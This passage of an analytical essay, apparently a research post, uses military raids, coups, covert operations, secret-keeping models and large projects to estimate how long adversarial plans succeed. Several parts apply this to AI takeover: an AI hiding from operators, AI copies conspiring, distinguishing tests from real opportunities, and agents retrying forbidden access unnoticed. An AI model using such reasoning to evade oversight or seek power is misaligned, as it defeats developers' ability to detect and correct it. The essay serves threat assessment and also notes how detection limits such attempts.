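Correction has to be stronger in a chaotic system, because the error grows between one adjustment and the next. If the error grows fivefold with each bounce, a pinball player who adjusts once per bounce has to remove 80% of it each time just to stop it growing. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* pointed out that control of such a system lasts only as long as the intervention does.

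A planner whose results arrive late must correct cautiously, and even then it loses some accuracy. In the example, suppose the planner only learns its deviation from three steps ago and corrects by half of that amount. The correction no longer matches the current deviation, and the errors swing back and forth more and more widely. Correcting by only a fifth keeps the errors under control, with a typical error of about 2.3.

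Feedback can mislead a planner. If every reading is five units too high, the planner will consistently end up five units below its target. An opponent who can falsify what the planner sees may not need to block any of its actions.

Even accurate news helps only if the planner uses it well. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), researchers gave small language models either the latest news about a question or every update in order. The full history brought no consistent improvement, and with it the larger of these models often became worse at changing their forecasts in the same direction as people did. All of these models were much less capable than today's best.

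**Irreversible steps.** Suppose the plan ends for good if the deviation exceeds four units. If feedback removes half the deviation at each step, the chance of this is about 5% over 100 steps and about 40% over 1,000. Without correction, the plan would almost certainly fail within 100 steps. Feedback keeps the typical error constant, but the risk of a fatal error still adds up, much as it does under the product rule.

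Random shocks often cancel each other, but an opponent can push in the same direction every time. If it pushes by one unit at each step, the corrected process settles two units off target, while an uncorrected one is 100 units off after 100 steps. So feedback helps a great deal against a persistent opponent. It helps much less if the opponent learns how the planner reacts and pushes harder whenever the planner corrects, or cuts off the planner's information.

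### Why a planner may do better by looking less far ahead

A planner with feedback still has to decide how far ahead to look before each action. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that looking further ahead can lead to worse decisions when the planner's model of the world is inaccurate, even if the extra calculation is not a concern.

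The researchers generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten possible situations and two possible actions in each situation. For each problem, the planner estimated from limited experience what each action would lead to, then worked out the policy (a rule that gives an action for every situation) that was best according to those estimates. A discount factor γ set how much weight the planner gave to later rewards, which corresponds to looking about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The researchers scored every policy in the true problem with γ at 0.99, or about 100 steps.

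The planner usually chose better policies when it used a much shorter horizon. The best discount factor, γ, rose as the planner got more data, but even with the most data that Jiang and colleagues tried, it averaged no more than about 0.65, a horizon of roughly three steps.

The reason is overfitting, in which a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. If a planner counts only the immediate reward, just one policy can be best. As it looks further ahead, more policies could be best, depending on what the actions lead to. In problems of this size, there are at least 256 candidates at a long enough horizon. With more candidates, the planner is more likely to pick one that looks good only because its model is wrong.

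Jiang and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the planner's loss, which has one part due to ignoring the distant future and another due to planning with an inaccurate model. The second part grows at least as fast as the square of the horizon and is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. A planner would therefore need at least 16 times as much data to double its horizon without increasing that part of the bound.

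The same thing can happen when a planner observes the real situation after every step. In tests of *HaM-World* (2026), a system that learns to control simulated machines, the best distance to look ahead was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 9% to 86% lower than at its usual six steps. The best distance can also vary within a task. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that plans further ahead in situations where the model is more reliable.

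### What a more intelligent planner would gain

Better models lengthen the best planning horizon, so a planner with superior intelligence could look further ahead than people do. How much further depends on the subject. It might foresee a weapons programme decades ahead from signs that most people miss, but in a strongly chaotic system even vastly better knowledge would extend its forecasts only a little. Barak and Edelman are probably right that an intricate ten-year strategy, with each move worked out in advance, would fail for almost any planner.

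A planner that understood this would work one stage at a time, like Zuckerberg in the AI Futures Project's example. It would then need good forecasts only for as long as it takes to notice a problem and respond, which may be seconds for software. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that the limits on prediction would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. That seems right, since people face the same chaos and usually react more slowly. But the planner could still lose, because its opponents can observe and adjust too.

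A planner that relies on feedback has to keep gathering information and intervening, and both give other people a chance to notice it, mislead it or shut it out. An AI that openly runs a company can ask for reports every hour and correct its mistakes the same day. One that is hiding from its operators may have to act rarely and on poor information, so it would need to predict much more of what happens between its actions.

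## What military operations show

Soldiers carry out long plans while an enemy tries to make those plans fail. Historians have described many campaigns in enough detail to count how often the attackers achieved their goals, and official reviews sometimes identify which part of a failed operation went wrong.

### Friction

In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz wrote that "everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He compared war to a journey. Towards evening, a traveller expects to cover the last two stages in a few hours, with fresh horses on a good road. But at the next station he finds no horses, or only poor ones. Then the road gets hilly and rough, night falls, and he is glad to reach any inn. Clausewitz called such difficulties friction. War adds danger, exhaustion and unreliable information, and he grouped all of these as "general friction".

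The product rule describes friction badly, because most of these setbacks use up time and strength without ending the journey. If a night march should take ten hours and the army has twelve hours of darkness, the troops still arrive before dawn with delays of 10% at every stage, but delays of 25% leave them in the open at daybreak. Friction is therefore most dangerous to plans with little slack.

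In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, the defence analyst Barry Watts doubted that sensors and computer networks would remove most friction, though many American officers in the 1990s hoped they would. Technology does not change the fact that people under stress have limited attention, that the information a commander needs is scattered among many people and places, and that small events can have large consequences. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had an enormous technical advantage over Iraq, but its planners had only two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing began, and inspectors later found more than twenty.

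Watts thought the balance of friction between the two sides mattered more than the total. A confused army can win if its opponent is more confused. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (*Naval War College Review*, 2024) similarly argues that new technology reduces some kinds of friction, amplifies others and may add new ones. For example, a network that shows a general every unit also gives the enemy something to jam.

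### Can a strategy reach a distant goal?

An army can overcome friction, win its battles and still not achieve what its government went to war for. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000), the political scientist Richard Betts defines strategy as "a plan for using military means to achieve political ends" and replies to ten arguments that such plans don't work.

Some critics argue that people mistake luck for wisdom. Britain's decision to fight on in 1940, which now looks wise, succeeded partly because Hitler later attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States. Others argue that war is too complex for anyone to control, so results have little to do with plans. Still others argue that leaders misjudge their opponents, and that opponents misread threats meant to influence them. In their view, armies also pursue what they can measure, such as ground taken, and lose sight of the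 political aim, while democratic governments combine rival plans into compromises that may work worse than any of them.

Betts accepts much of this. He replies that a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a gamble was sensible, but that some gambles are still better than others and strategists can try to identify them. War is often unpredictable, but not wholly so. Anyone who believed that no action had foreseeable results would have no reason to choose one policy over another, including peace. Betts concludes that any particular strategy has weak prospects at best, but he still thinks governments need one, because without it they would be killing people for no purpose. In practice, this view favours simple strategies and fewer wars. In *The Trouble with Strategy*, Betts (2001) applies Clausewitz's remark about simple things to strategy.

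His conclusion is close to Barak and Edelman's view of ten-year plans. It is less reassuring than it sounds, because governments have kept starting wars despite the poor odds, and those wars did great harm whether or not anyone achieved their aims.

### Counting surprise attacks

Barton Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) contains the largest set of counts on these questions. He collected 68 cases from 1914 to 1968 in which strategic surprise or deception opened a war, campaign or major battle. He added 47 smaller examples and, for comparison, 53 operations with neither. The 168 operations came from 16 wars. He left out commando raids, and only two of the attacks began with fewer than 5,000 men.

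Whaley distinguished five ways to surprise a defender: by attacking at all, or by the time, place, strength or style of the attack. He judged success by what the attacking commander had hoped to achieve. This table groups his results for 167 operations:

| Ways in which the attack surprised the defender | Operations | Defeat | Well below expectations | About as intended | Well above expectations |
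|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 59% | 24% | 15% | 2% |
| One or two | 58 | 16% | 19% | 47% | 19% |
| Three to five | 50 | 2% | 24% | 40% | 34% |

Attackers did at least as well as they intended in 17% of operations without surprise, 66% of those with one or two kinds of surprise, and 74% of those with more. Most of the improvement came with the first one or two kinds, so attackers didn't need to hide everything. After the First World War, the attackers who achieved surprise and met their aims had on average only 10–20% more troops than the defenders.

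These figures probably exaggerate the effect. Whaley did not pick his operations at random, and he acknowledged that commanders who think deceptively might also be better at winning. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, he wrote that he had treated lopsided casualties, and results far from what the commander expected, as clues that surprise or deception had occurred. He was therefore more likely to look for surprise in successful attacks. Selection can make a large difference. James Skeffington's *Military Deception in Focus* found deception in 30–53% of a random sample of 40 historical battles, while earlier estimates had been above 80%.

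Whaley's counts of delays are more useful for judging how well plans withstand setbacks. Of 162 large operations with a planned starting date, 71 (44%) started late, and 32 of those were postponed more than once. The true share of late starts was probably higher, because he counted operations as punctual when he had no information. The main causes of delay were weather and administrative failure. Attackers still achieved surprise in 65% of the late operations, compared with 58% of the punctual ones.

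Leaks also did less damage than one would expect. In every case of surprise that Whaley studied, the defender had received some warning. In ten cases, defenders also obtained detailed documents about the attacker's plans. They believed all five sets that were fake and dismissed four of the five that were real. A model that treats secrecy as a step that either succeeds or fails would have counted many successful attacks as failures.

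Attackers also did better when they kept several options open. The military writer B. H. Liddell Hart compared a plan to a tree, which needs branches to bear fruit. Whaley tested a version of this idea by counting how many places an attacker threatened before striking. Defenders anticipated where the attack would come in 23 of 49 operations with one threatened place, but in only 4 of 26 with three or four and none of the seven with five or more. Each extra threat requires troops and effort, but the attacker doesn't need the defender to fall for all of them.

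Landings from the sea offer a rough test of whether complexity makes operations fail. Whaley considered them probably the hardest type of operation, because armies, navies and air forces have to work together and a failure on the beach can be a disaster. Attackers did at least as well as intended in 18 of 33 landings (55%), compared with 50% of his other operations, so complexity doesn't seem to have made the landings less successful. However, 85% of the landings achieved surprise, a much higher share than on land, and commanders may have attempted only the landings they had prepared best. Whaley's tables don't sort operations by duration or number of steps, so they can't be used to estimate a hazard rate for military plans.

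### Eight helicopters

The American attempt to rescue hostages from Tehran in April 1980 shows more clearly how one step can end a plan. Eight helicopters took off from an aircraft carrier and flew through the night to a meeting point in the Iranian desert called Desert One. The plan required at least six to continue from there and carry the rescuers to a hiding place near Tehran. The next night, the rescuers would drive into the city, storm the embassy, and take the hostages to a nearby stadium. The helicopters would then fly them to an airfield that other troops had captured.

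Only five helicopters were fit to continue. One crew abandoned its aircraft after a warning light indicated a possible crack in a rotor blade. Another turned back when its instruments failed in a cloud of dust. A third helicopter reached Desert One with a broken hydraulic pump. The commanders called off the mission, and during the withdrawal a helicopter hit a transport plane, killing eight servicemen.

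If each helicopter has a chance p of staying serviceable, and the failures are independent, the chance that exactly k out of eight do so is

C(8, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(8 − k)

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k helicopters from eight. At a p of 75%, the chances of having exactly six, seven and eight are 31%, 27% and 10%, which add up to 68%. These are the chances of having at least six with different numbers of helicopters:

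| Helicopters sent | p = 75% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18% | 53% |
| 8 | 68% | 96% |
| 10 | 92% | 99.8% |
| 12 | 99% | practically 100% |

Two spare helicopters therefore greatly improved the odds of success, but they were enough only if the aircraft were very reliable. The official review, by six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway, concluded that planners without constraints would have asked for at least ten helicopters, and perhaps eleven or twelve. But secrecy dominated the planning, and a small force was easier to hide.

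The failures may not have been independent, since the seven helicopters still flying after the first failure all met the same dust. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each helicopter has a 95% chance of remaining usable on a clear night and 55% on a dusty one, and that half of all nights are dusty. The average is still 75%, but the chance of having at least six out of eight falls from 68% to 61%. Twelve helicopters would raise it to 87%, rather than the 99% in the table, because spares give less protection against a cause that affects all of them.

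Secrecy also cut the crews off from feedback. Weather specialists had identified the risk of dust, but the pilots never learned of it. The crews kept radio silence, and the pilot who turned back did not know the weather at Desert One was clear. According to the Holloway review, he would have continued if he had known. The units had also never rehearsed the whole operation together.

Six working helicopters would only have got the rescuers to the next stage. If the mission had five more stages, each with a 90% chance of success, combining these with the 68% calculated above would give it a 40% chance overall. Any planner who wants to hide faces the same conflict, because spare equipment, rehearsals and communication make a plan more reliable but also easier to detect.

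### Operations that survived their losses

The raid that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011 also lost a helicopter. One of the two Black Hawks carrying the assault team lost lift and crashed inside the walls of his compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Nobody was badly hurt, and the team continued the attack on foot. Larger helicopters were waiting within reach, and one replaced the wrecked Black Hawk. The Americans were on the ground for only about 40 minutes, which left Pakistani forces little time to respond.

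The team had rehearsed on full-size models of the compound, but the models reportedly had wire fences where the real compound had solid walls. The walls disturbed the air beneath the helicopter and contributed to the crash. The rehearsals had not revealed this danger, but they still helped the team recover, because everyone knew the building and the task well enough to start from a different place.

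A rehearsed backup plan had helped in a similar way at Son Tay in 1970, when American troops raided a prison camp in North Vietnam. One helicopter landed its men at the wrong site. The others switched to a version of the plan that they had practised for that situation, and the missing group soon joined them. The raiders took the camp without losing anyone, but the North Vietnamese had moved the prisoners months earlier, and recovering from errors during the raid could not correct the mistaken belief that they were still there.

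Some attacks can lose most of their force and still succeed. In September 1943, the British sent six midget submarines against German warships in Norway. Only two laid explosives under the battleship *Tirpitz*, but the damage put the ship out of action for about six months. If each submarine had a one-in-three chance of success and one success was enough, the attack had a 91% chance of succeeding. With the same odds, a plan that required all six to succeed would have worked about once in 700 attempts.

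Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases at once on 1 June 2025. Its security service had hidden 117 drones in wooden cabins on lorries, which drivers took close to the bases. The roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out. One lorry caught fire before it could launch its drones at a base in the far east, and some other bases suffered little damage. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed roughly ten of them. Even the lower figure was a serious loss for Russia, which no longer makes most of the bombers that were hit.

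If the attack on each of five bases had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one would succeed 97% of the time, but all five would succeed only 3% of the time. The short attack stage could tolerate many failures, but every attack depended on the same preparations, which took about 18 months. If Russian investigators had discovered the workshop where the team assembled its cargo, they could have stopped the attacks on every base. If the preparations had a 40% chance of staying undiscovered, adding a hundred more bases would not have raised the operation's overall chance of success above 40%.

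The American seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 relied on overwhelming resources. According to General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, more than 150 aircraft took part, and the force waited for good weather after months of planning and rehearsal. Venezuelan fire hit one helicopter, but it could still fly. Few other actors could have so much spare capacity, or keep a force that size waiting so long without giving up the plan.

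In all these operations, the dangerous part was short, the people involved knew the task well, and the loss of one machine or target did not stop the rest. The planners did much of the work in advance, when they had more time to notice and fix mistakes. An AI system or a small group could copy some of this, particularly by attacking many computer systems at once. It would still have to get through the preparation, and every rehearsal in the real world would give others another chance to notice the plan.

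### Famous raids and lasting results

Well-known raids are a poor guide to how often raids succeed. People remember great successes and disasters, but never hear about many of the operations that commanders cancel. Large surveys can also mislead. Liddell Hart surveyed more than 280 campaigns and reported that a direct attack on the enemy's main army had brought a decisive result in only six. As Whaley points out, Liddell Hart never published the list or said how many indirect attacks had been decisive, so nobody can check the comparison.

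Features shared by successful raids are weak evidence of what makes raids succeed, unless failed raids lacked them. William McRaven, who later commanded the Abbottabad raid, studied eight operations, most of them successful, for his 1995 book *Spec Ops* and recommended simplicity, security, repetition, surprise, speed and purpose. His advice is plausible, but measuring how much each feature helps would require applying the same standards to a representative set of failures.

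A successful raid may also achieve little. Killing bin Laden did not end al-Qaeda, and Russia kept bombing Ukraine after losing aircraft. In Venezuela, Maduro's vice-president took over and much of his government stayed in place at first. If a raid has a 90% chance of success, and a successful raid has a 30% chance of achieving its political goal, the whole plan has a 27% chance, which perfect execution would raise only to 30%.

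Attackers who depend on surprise may be especially likely to fail in this way. They may win a battle but rarely win the war, according to a lecture from CHDS, an American centre for homeland security education, that draws on the military historian Michael Handel. A weak attacker often takes a great risk because it cannot win an ordinary contest, and it is still weak when the surprise wears off. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor are among Whaley's cases of strategic surprise, and both countries lost the war.

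A failed opening can also lead to victory. In 1956 Fidel Castro announced that he would invade Cuba before the end of the year, then landed late with 82 men. They lost their radio equipment, and only about a dozen reached safety in the mountains. Castro had to wait two months for a *New York Times* interview to prove that he was alive. In Whaley's account, the dictator, Fulgencio Batista, gradually lost the support of the United States, the Cuban middle class and his own army because of unrest in the cities and the news that Castro had survived. About a thousand guerrillas eventually outlasted more than 15,000 regular soldiers. The landing had failed by almost any military standard, but the survivors could hide, change their methods and wait for the government to weaken.

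## What coups, covert action and secret plots show

Castro fought for two years to take power, while officers who stage a coup try to take it within a day or two from inside the government. Coups, covert operations and assassination plots are the closest human record of a small group seeking power against opposition while hiding its intentions. About half of known coup attempts succeed, but that figure leaves out the many plots that fail before anyone outside hears of them.

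### Coups

Powell and Thyne (2011) define a coup attempt in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* as an illegal and open move by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the country's leader. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By this standard, 227 of 457 attempts succeeded (49.7%). *Coups and regimes* gives a later count from the same data of 245 successes in 491 attempts since 1950 (49.9%).

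The success rate of coups has varied over time. Twelve of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded, which Powell and Thyne describe as a spike. But if every attempt had a 50% chance of success, 12 or more of 18 would succeed about one time in eight.

Holding power for a week is also a modest achievement. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), coups rarely produce the gains their leaders promise and tend to lead to more coups. Some leaders in the data who took power in a coup soon became targets of coups themselves.

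Powell and Thyne left out plots and rumours because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression, and because nobody can tell whether a real one would have gone ahead. In October 2000, for example, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers for an alleged plot, but they had made no open move. Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 alleged coups from earlier lists and rejected about 810, including 167 in which nobody had openly tried to seize control.

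The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, includes conspiracies. For 1945 to early 2026, it lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. Counting the conspiracies lowers the success rate from 54% to 41%. The counts also depend on definitions, since the Cline Center added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

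Even the lower figure includes only conspiracies that somebody discovered and reported. Nobody knows how many other plots collapsed without leaving a trace, but if there were 1,000, the success rate would be 22%. The success rate of coups therefore mainly describes the last stage of a long plan, after the plotters have found allies, kept their secret and decided that the odds were good enough.

### Covert operations and assassinations

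Government archives record some plans that never became visible. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke used them to study American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War, and *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021) discusses her results. The United States began 64 covert operations between 1947 and 1989, and 25 of them (39%) brought an American-backed government to power. Overt operations succeeded 66% of the time, but there were only six, so one different outcome would have changed that rate by 17 percentage points.

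Success rates varied widely between targets. The first 18 operations against hostile communist governments all relied on supporting dissident groups, and all of them failed. The first success of this kind came in Afghanistan, which Soviet troops left in 1989. Operations meant to prevent a future threat, or to keep control of a neighbouring region, succeeded about half the time. The United States did best against weak democracies that were its own allies. Even a planner with far more money and skill than its target failed regularly when the target had a powerful protector and an effective secret police.

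Leaders kept making attempts despite poor results. O'Rourke argues that secrecy moderately lowers the chance of success but dramatically reduces the burden of an attempt, so leaders thought they might as well try. Grauer finds this persistence hard to reconcile with O'Rourke's view that leaders weighed the odds rationally. For estimating risk, the persistence matters more than the reason for it, because an actor that can withstand failure will make many attempts even when each has a low chance of success.

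The failures also did harm. Governments that survived an American attempt to remove them were considerably more likely to get into a military dispute with the United States in the next ten years. Targeted countries were also more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing, especially if the attempt had failed. They may have been less stable to begin with, so the operations did not necessarily cause all of this violence.

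O'Rourke's data cover only one country, which could survive almost any failed operation. They leave out operations that remain classified and proposals that officials rejected.

Assassins succeed less often. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken collected data on attempts to kill national leaders from 1875 to 2004. Reason's *Kill Joy* (2008) gives their totals as 298 attempts and 59 deaths, a success rate of 20%. Again, the figures leave out would-be assassins who lost their nerve or whom the police caught on the way.

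In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken treat the outcome of an assassination attempt as partly random, which lets them compare countries whose leaders died with countries whose leaders survived. Georg Elser's attempt to kill Hitler shows how much can depend on luck. Elser spent more than thirty nights hollowing out a pillar in a Munich beer hall and hid a time bomb inside. In November 1939, fog prevented Hitler from flying, so he cut short his speech there to catch a train. The bomb exploded on schedule, 13 minutes after he left. Elser had carried out every step correctly, but he could not adjust the timer when Hitler's schedule changed.

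| Type of attempt | Period | Measure of success | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup attempts (Powell and Thyne) | 1950–2010 | Plotters hold power for seven days | 457 | 50% |
| Coup attempts and known conspiracies (Cline Center) | 1945–2026 | The coup takes place | 1,161 | 41% |
| US covert regime change (O'Rourke) | 1947–1989 | US-backed government takes power | 64 | 39% |
| Assassination attempts (Jones and Olken) | 1875–2004 | The leader dies | 298 | 20% |

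The table does not show that killing a leader is harder than overthrowing one. A lone attacker can try with a pistol and hardly any preparation, while a coup usually needs enough support before it can start. People who need so little to act will make more attempts with poor odds, which lowers their success rate.

### Making victory look certain

If a coup has a dozen steps that must all succeed, each step would have to work about 94% of the time for half of all attempts to succeed. That seems high for frightened people doing something for the first time against armed opponents. Part of the explanation may be that the datasets only include attempts that have already got past the hardest steps, and that not all the steps are necessary.

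The political scientist Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. Singh analyses a coup as a coordination game, in which each player does best by choosing what the others choose. Most officers are not part of the plot and must quickly decide which side to support. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains, they can't easily tell whether a coup is succeeding, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

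An officer may command only one unit among many and stand to lose his career, or his life, if he backs the losing side. In that position, joining a coup is safer than resisting it if he thinks it has more than a 50% chance of success. His opinion of the government makes little difference, because his unit is too small to decide the outcome. If every officer expects the others to join, they all join and the coup succeeds, but if they expect each other to stay loyal, it fails, even if they all dislike the president.

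Plotters therefore try to convince the army that they have already won. A review of the book in Australian Outlook describes how they bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has changed sides, which Singh calls "making a fact". Seizing a broadcasting station helps because every officer hears the announcement and knows the others have heard it too. Coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, probably in part because an announcement that the army has taken over is more believable from a general than from a captain.

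Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coup needs ten commanders and each has an 80% chance of joining. If they decide independently, all ten join about 11% of the time. Now suppose the plotters have a 60% chance of making victory look certain. Each commander has a 98% chance of joining if it does look certain and a 53% chance if it doesn't. The average is still 80%, but because the commanders' decisions now depend on the same thing, all ten join about 49% of the time.

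A coup that works this way can succeed even if much of it is badly executed. In Iran in 1953, the first attempt to remove the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq, went wrong almost at once. He had received a warning, his guards arrested the officer who brought the order dismissing him, and the Shah fled the country. Four days later, crowds and army units overthrew Mosaddeq anyway. Powell and Thyne think this coup would have been unlikely without the CIA's influence, although Iranians carried it out.

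Coordination can also turn a small failure into a complete one. The leaders of the Soviet coup of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, who climbed onto a tank in Moscow and denounced them. Soldiers could see that the plotters did not control the capital, and the coup collapsed after three days.

In Niger, soldiers seized an airbase beside the capital's airport on 29 August 2026 and fought near the presidential palace and the national television station. They surrendered by the end of the day, according to RANE's *Niger Junta Thwarts Coup Attempt With Support From Russia's Africa Corps* (2026). *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Asadu, 2026) also reports that Russian troops helped the loyalists. Foreign soldiers are useful against a bluff because they have less reason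 to care which side the rest of the local army will choose.

Singh found a strong correlation between success and the plotters' ability to project control. Some of the causation may run the other way, since plotters who are already winning can more easily appear in control. Still, the Council on Foreign Relations warns American officials that declaring a coup too early can turn a shaky attempt into a successful one.

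Counting steps probably makes coups look more fragile than they are, because a coup doesn't need almost all of its steps to go well. It does need a few visible ones to go well in the first hours, and plotters who fail at those rarely get a second try as quickly as the Shah's supporters did.

### How long a secret lasts

Before a coup becomes visible, the plotters have to stay hidden. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016) modelled how the chance of exposure grows with the number of people who know a secret and the time they have to keep it. If each of N people has a chance p of exposing the secret in a year, the chance that at least one does so is

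φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

if N stays the same. The next table uses an invented p of one in 10,000.

| People who know | 1 year | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 61% | 99% |

In this range, the risk of exposure depends roughly on the number of people multiplied by the number of years. A hundred people keeping a secret for ten years run about the same risk as a thousand people keeping it for one year.

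The original paper also applied the formula to conspiracies whose membership changes, where it doesn't work. Suppose the 1,000 people in the table share a secret for ten years, after which only 100 are still alive. The formula gives a 61% chance of exposure by year ten but only about 10% by year eleven, even though the chance that a secret has already come out cannot fall. This happens because the formula treats the smaller group as if it had existed from the start. Grimes fixed this in *Correction* (2016) by adding up the risk as it changes from year to year, which gives about 62% by year eleven.

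Readers had criticized Grimes's paper within days of publication. In *Responses do not address the heart of the mathematical flaws*, mjrobbins and RichardSJTol (2016) argued that removing the faulty equations left only a standard probability curve, and that the numbers Grimes had put into it were unsupportable. They also pointed out that statisticians had used survival models with changing risks since 1972.

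The second criticism is more serious, because correcting the algebra doesn't improve the estimate of p. Grimes based that estimate on scandals that had come to light, such as the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. It can't include conspiracies that remain secret, so the true rate of exposure could be much lower. The rate could also be higher for plots that police are looking for. The model gives good reason to expect large groups to leak sooner than small ones, but it can't be used to predict how long a particular plot will last.

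It also assumes that exposure stops the plan, but a leak ends a plot only if somebody believes it and acts in time. In every surprise attack Whaley studied, the defenders had received warnings and were still surprised.

### Failing without getting caught

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed repeatedly over several years and still killed people. It ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme by a non-state group and persisted despite repeated failures, according to Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* contrasts that programme, which never worked, with the cult's successful development of chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995, members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

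The cult had already released the same agent in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing several people. The police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. They raided the cult's buildings only after the Tokyo attack, which came nearly nine months after the one in Matsumoto.

A group like this doesn't need a high chance of success on any one attempt. It needs to survive its failures. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt leads the authorities to stop the group. A campaign ends in one of these two ways, so if the group keeps trying, the chance that it eventually succeeds is

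s / (s + (1 − s)d)

| Chance that a failure leads to the group's capture (d) | Chance of eventual success if s = 5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 84% |

The formula leaves out learning, which would help the group, and the chance that the group runs out of money or patience. Even so, it shows that the authorities can prevent most of the harm from a clumsy attacker by noticing its failures, without making any single attempt harder.

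Long survival after failure is some evidence that detection is weak. A group would survive ten failures about 3% of the time if each had a 30% chance of leading to arrest, and about 60% of the time if each had a 5% chance. But Aum Shinrikyo is famous because it survived long enough to attack Tokyo. Groups whose first failure led to arrest attract much less attention, so Aum's history probably makes survival look easier than it usually is.

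Whether a failure is noticed also affects whether plotters can try again. An attempted biological attack that makes nobody ill may leave the police with nothing to investigate, but a failed coup is public and shows the government whom to arrest. Groups whose failures go unnoticed can therefore keep trying even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed, while coup plotters usually need their first open attempt to work. CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) uses extensive interviews with cult members to reconstruct much of what outsiders had missed. Without those interviews, some of the cult's failures might still be unknown.

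### How far this carries over to AI systems

Copies of an AI system could have a great advantage in forming a conspiracy. Human plotters have to sound out each potential recruit, who may go to the police, but copies that already share a goal would not need to recruit one another. Grimes's model treats each conspirator as a separate source of leaks, whereas a thousand copies with the same dispositions might behave more like one person.

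This similarity also makes the copies easier to investigate. If one would confess under certain conditions, the others probably would too. Developers can test a copy in thousands of invented situations and read its messages, which police cannot do with a suspected general. They may still learn little if the system can tell a test from a real opportunity.

Winning people over is a harder problem for an AI. Coup plotters succeed when officers outside the plot expect one another to obey the new rulers. An AI has no rank, and an officer who learned that an AI was behind the announcement might doubt that others would obey it. It could imitate a trusted general's voice, but the real general might appear in public an hour later. It would also need people, or machines that people now control, to arrest a president and guard a palace. If it used a human figurehead, it would again depend on someone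 who could betray it. People using AI to seize power would have fewer of these handicaps.

An AI has never lived through a coup, but this may matter less, since most human plotters haven't led one before either. They have, however, spent their careers among the people whose reactions they need to predict, and written histories contain little about which officers in a particular army trust each other. An AI that had worked inside a defence ministry for years might know some of this too.

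These differences are too large for anyone to use 50%, 39% or 20% as the chance that an AI's plot would succeed. The rates also come from people who chose to act, often out of anger or fear of arrest. An AI that felt no such pressure might wait for much better odds.

The arithmetic of surviving failure applies more directly to AI agents. When an agent tries and fails to access a file it shouldn't, the attempt may look like an ordinary software error. If nobody investigates, the agent or another copy can try again, and d stays low. But an AI would have more to lose from discovery than Aum's members did, because developers who recognised one such attempt could restrict or shut down every copy they control.

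## What large projects show

Unlike plotters, who have to hide from people who would stop them, the builders of a railway or a power station usually have legal authority and plenty of money, and they can openly ask for more time when something goes wrong. Their record shows how well long plans survive ordinary surprises when no enemy is working against them. Very few large projects do everything their promoters promised, although a great many get built.

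### Promises about cost, time and benefits

Bent Flyvbjerg, a management professor at Oxford, has spent decades collecting the results of large projects. *How Big Things Get Done*, his 2023 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, draws on more than 16,000 projects, from dams and Olympic Games to computer systems. Gardner summarises the results in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023). Flyvbjerg's colleague Alexander Budzier gives newer figures in the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026).

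| Promises kept | 2023 (over 16,000 projects) | 2026 (over 22,000 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | a little under half | 50% |
| Budget and schedule | 8.5% | 8% |
| Budget, schedule and benefits | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Flyvbjerg told Thought Economics that only the last group can count as successful, if success means delivering what was promised on budget and on time. By this standard, a project that opens late is a failure, however useful it proves.

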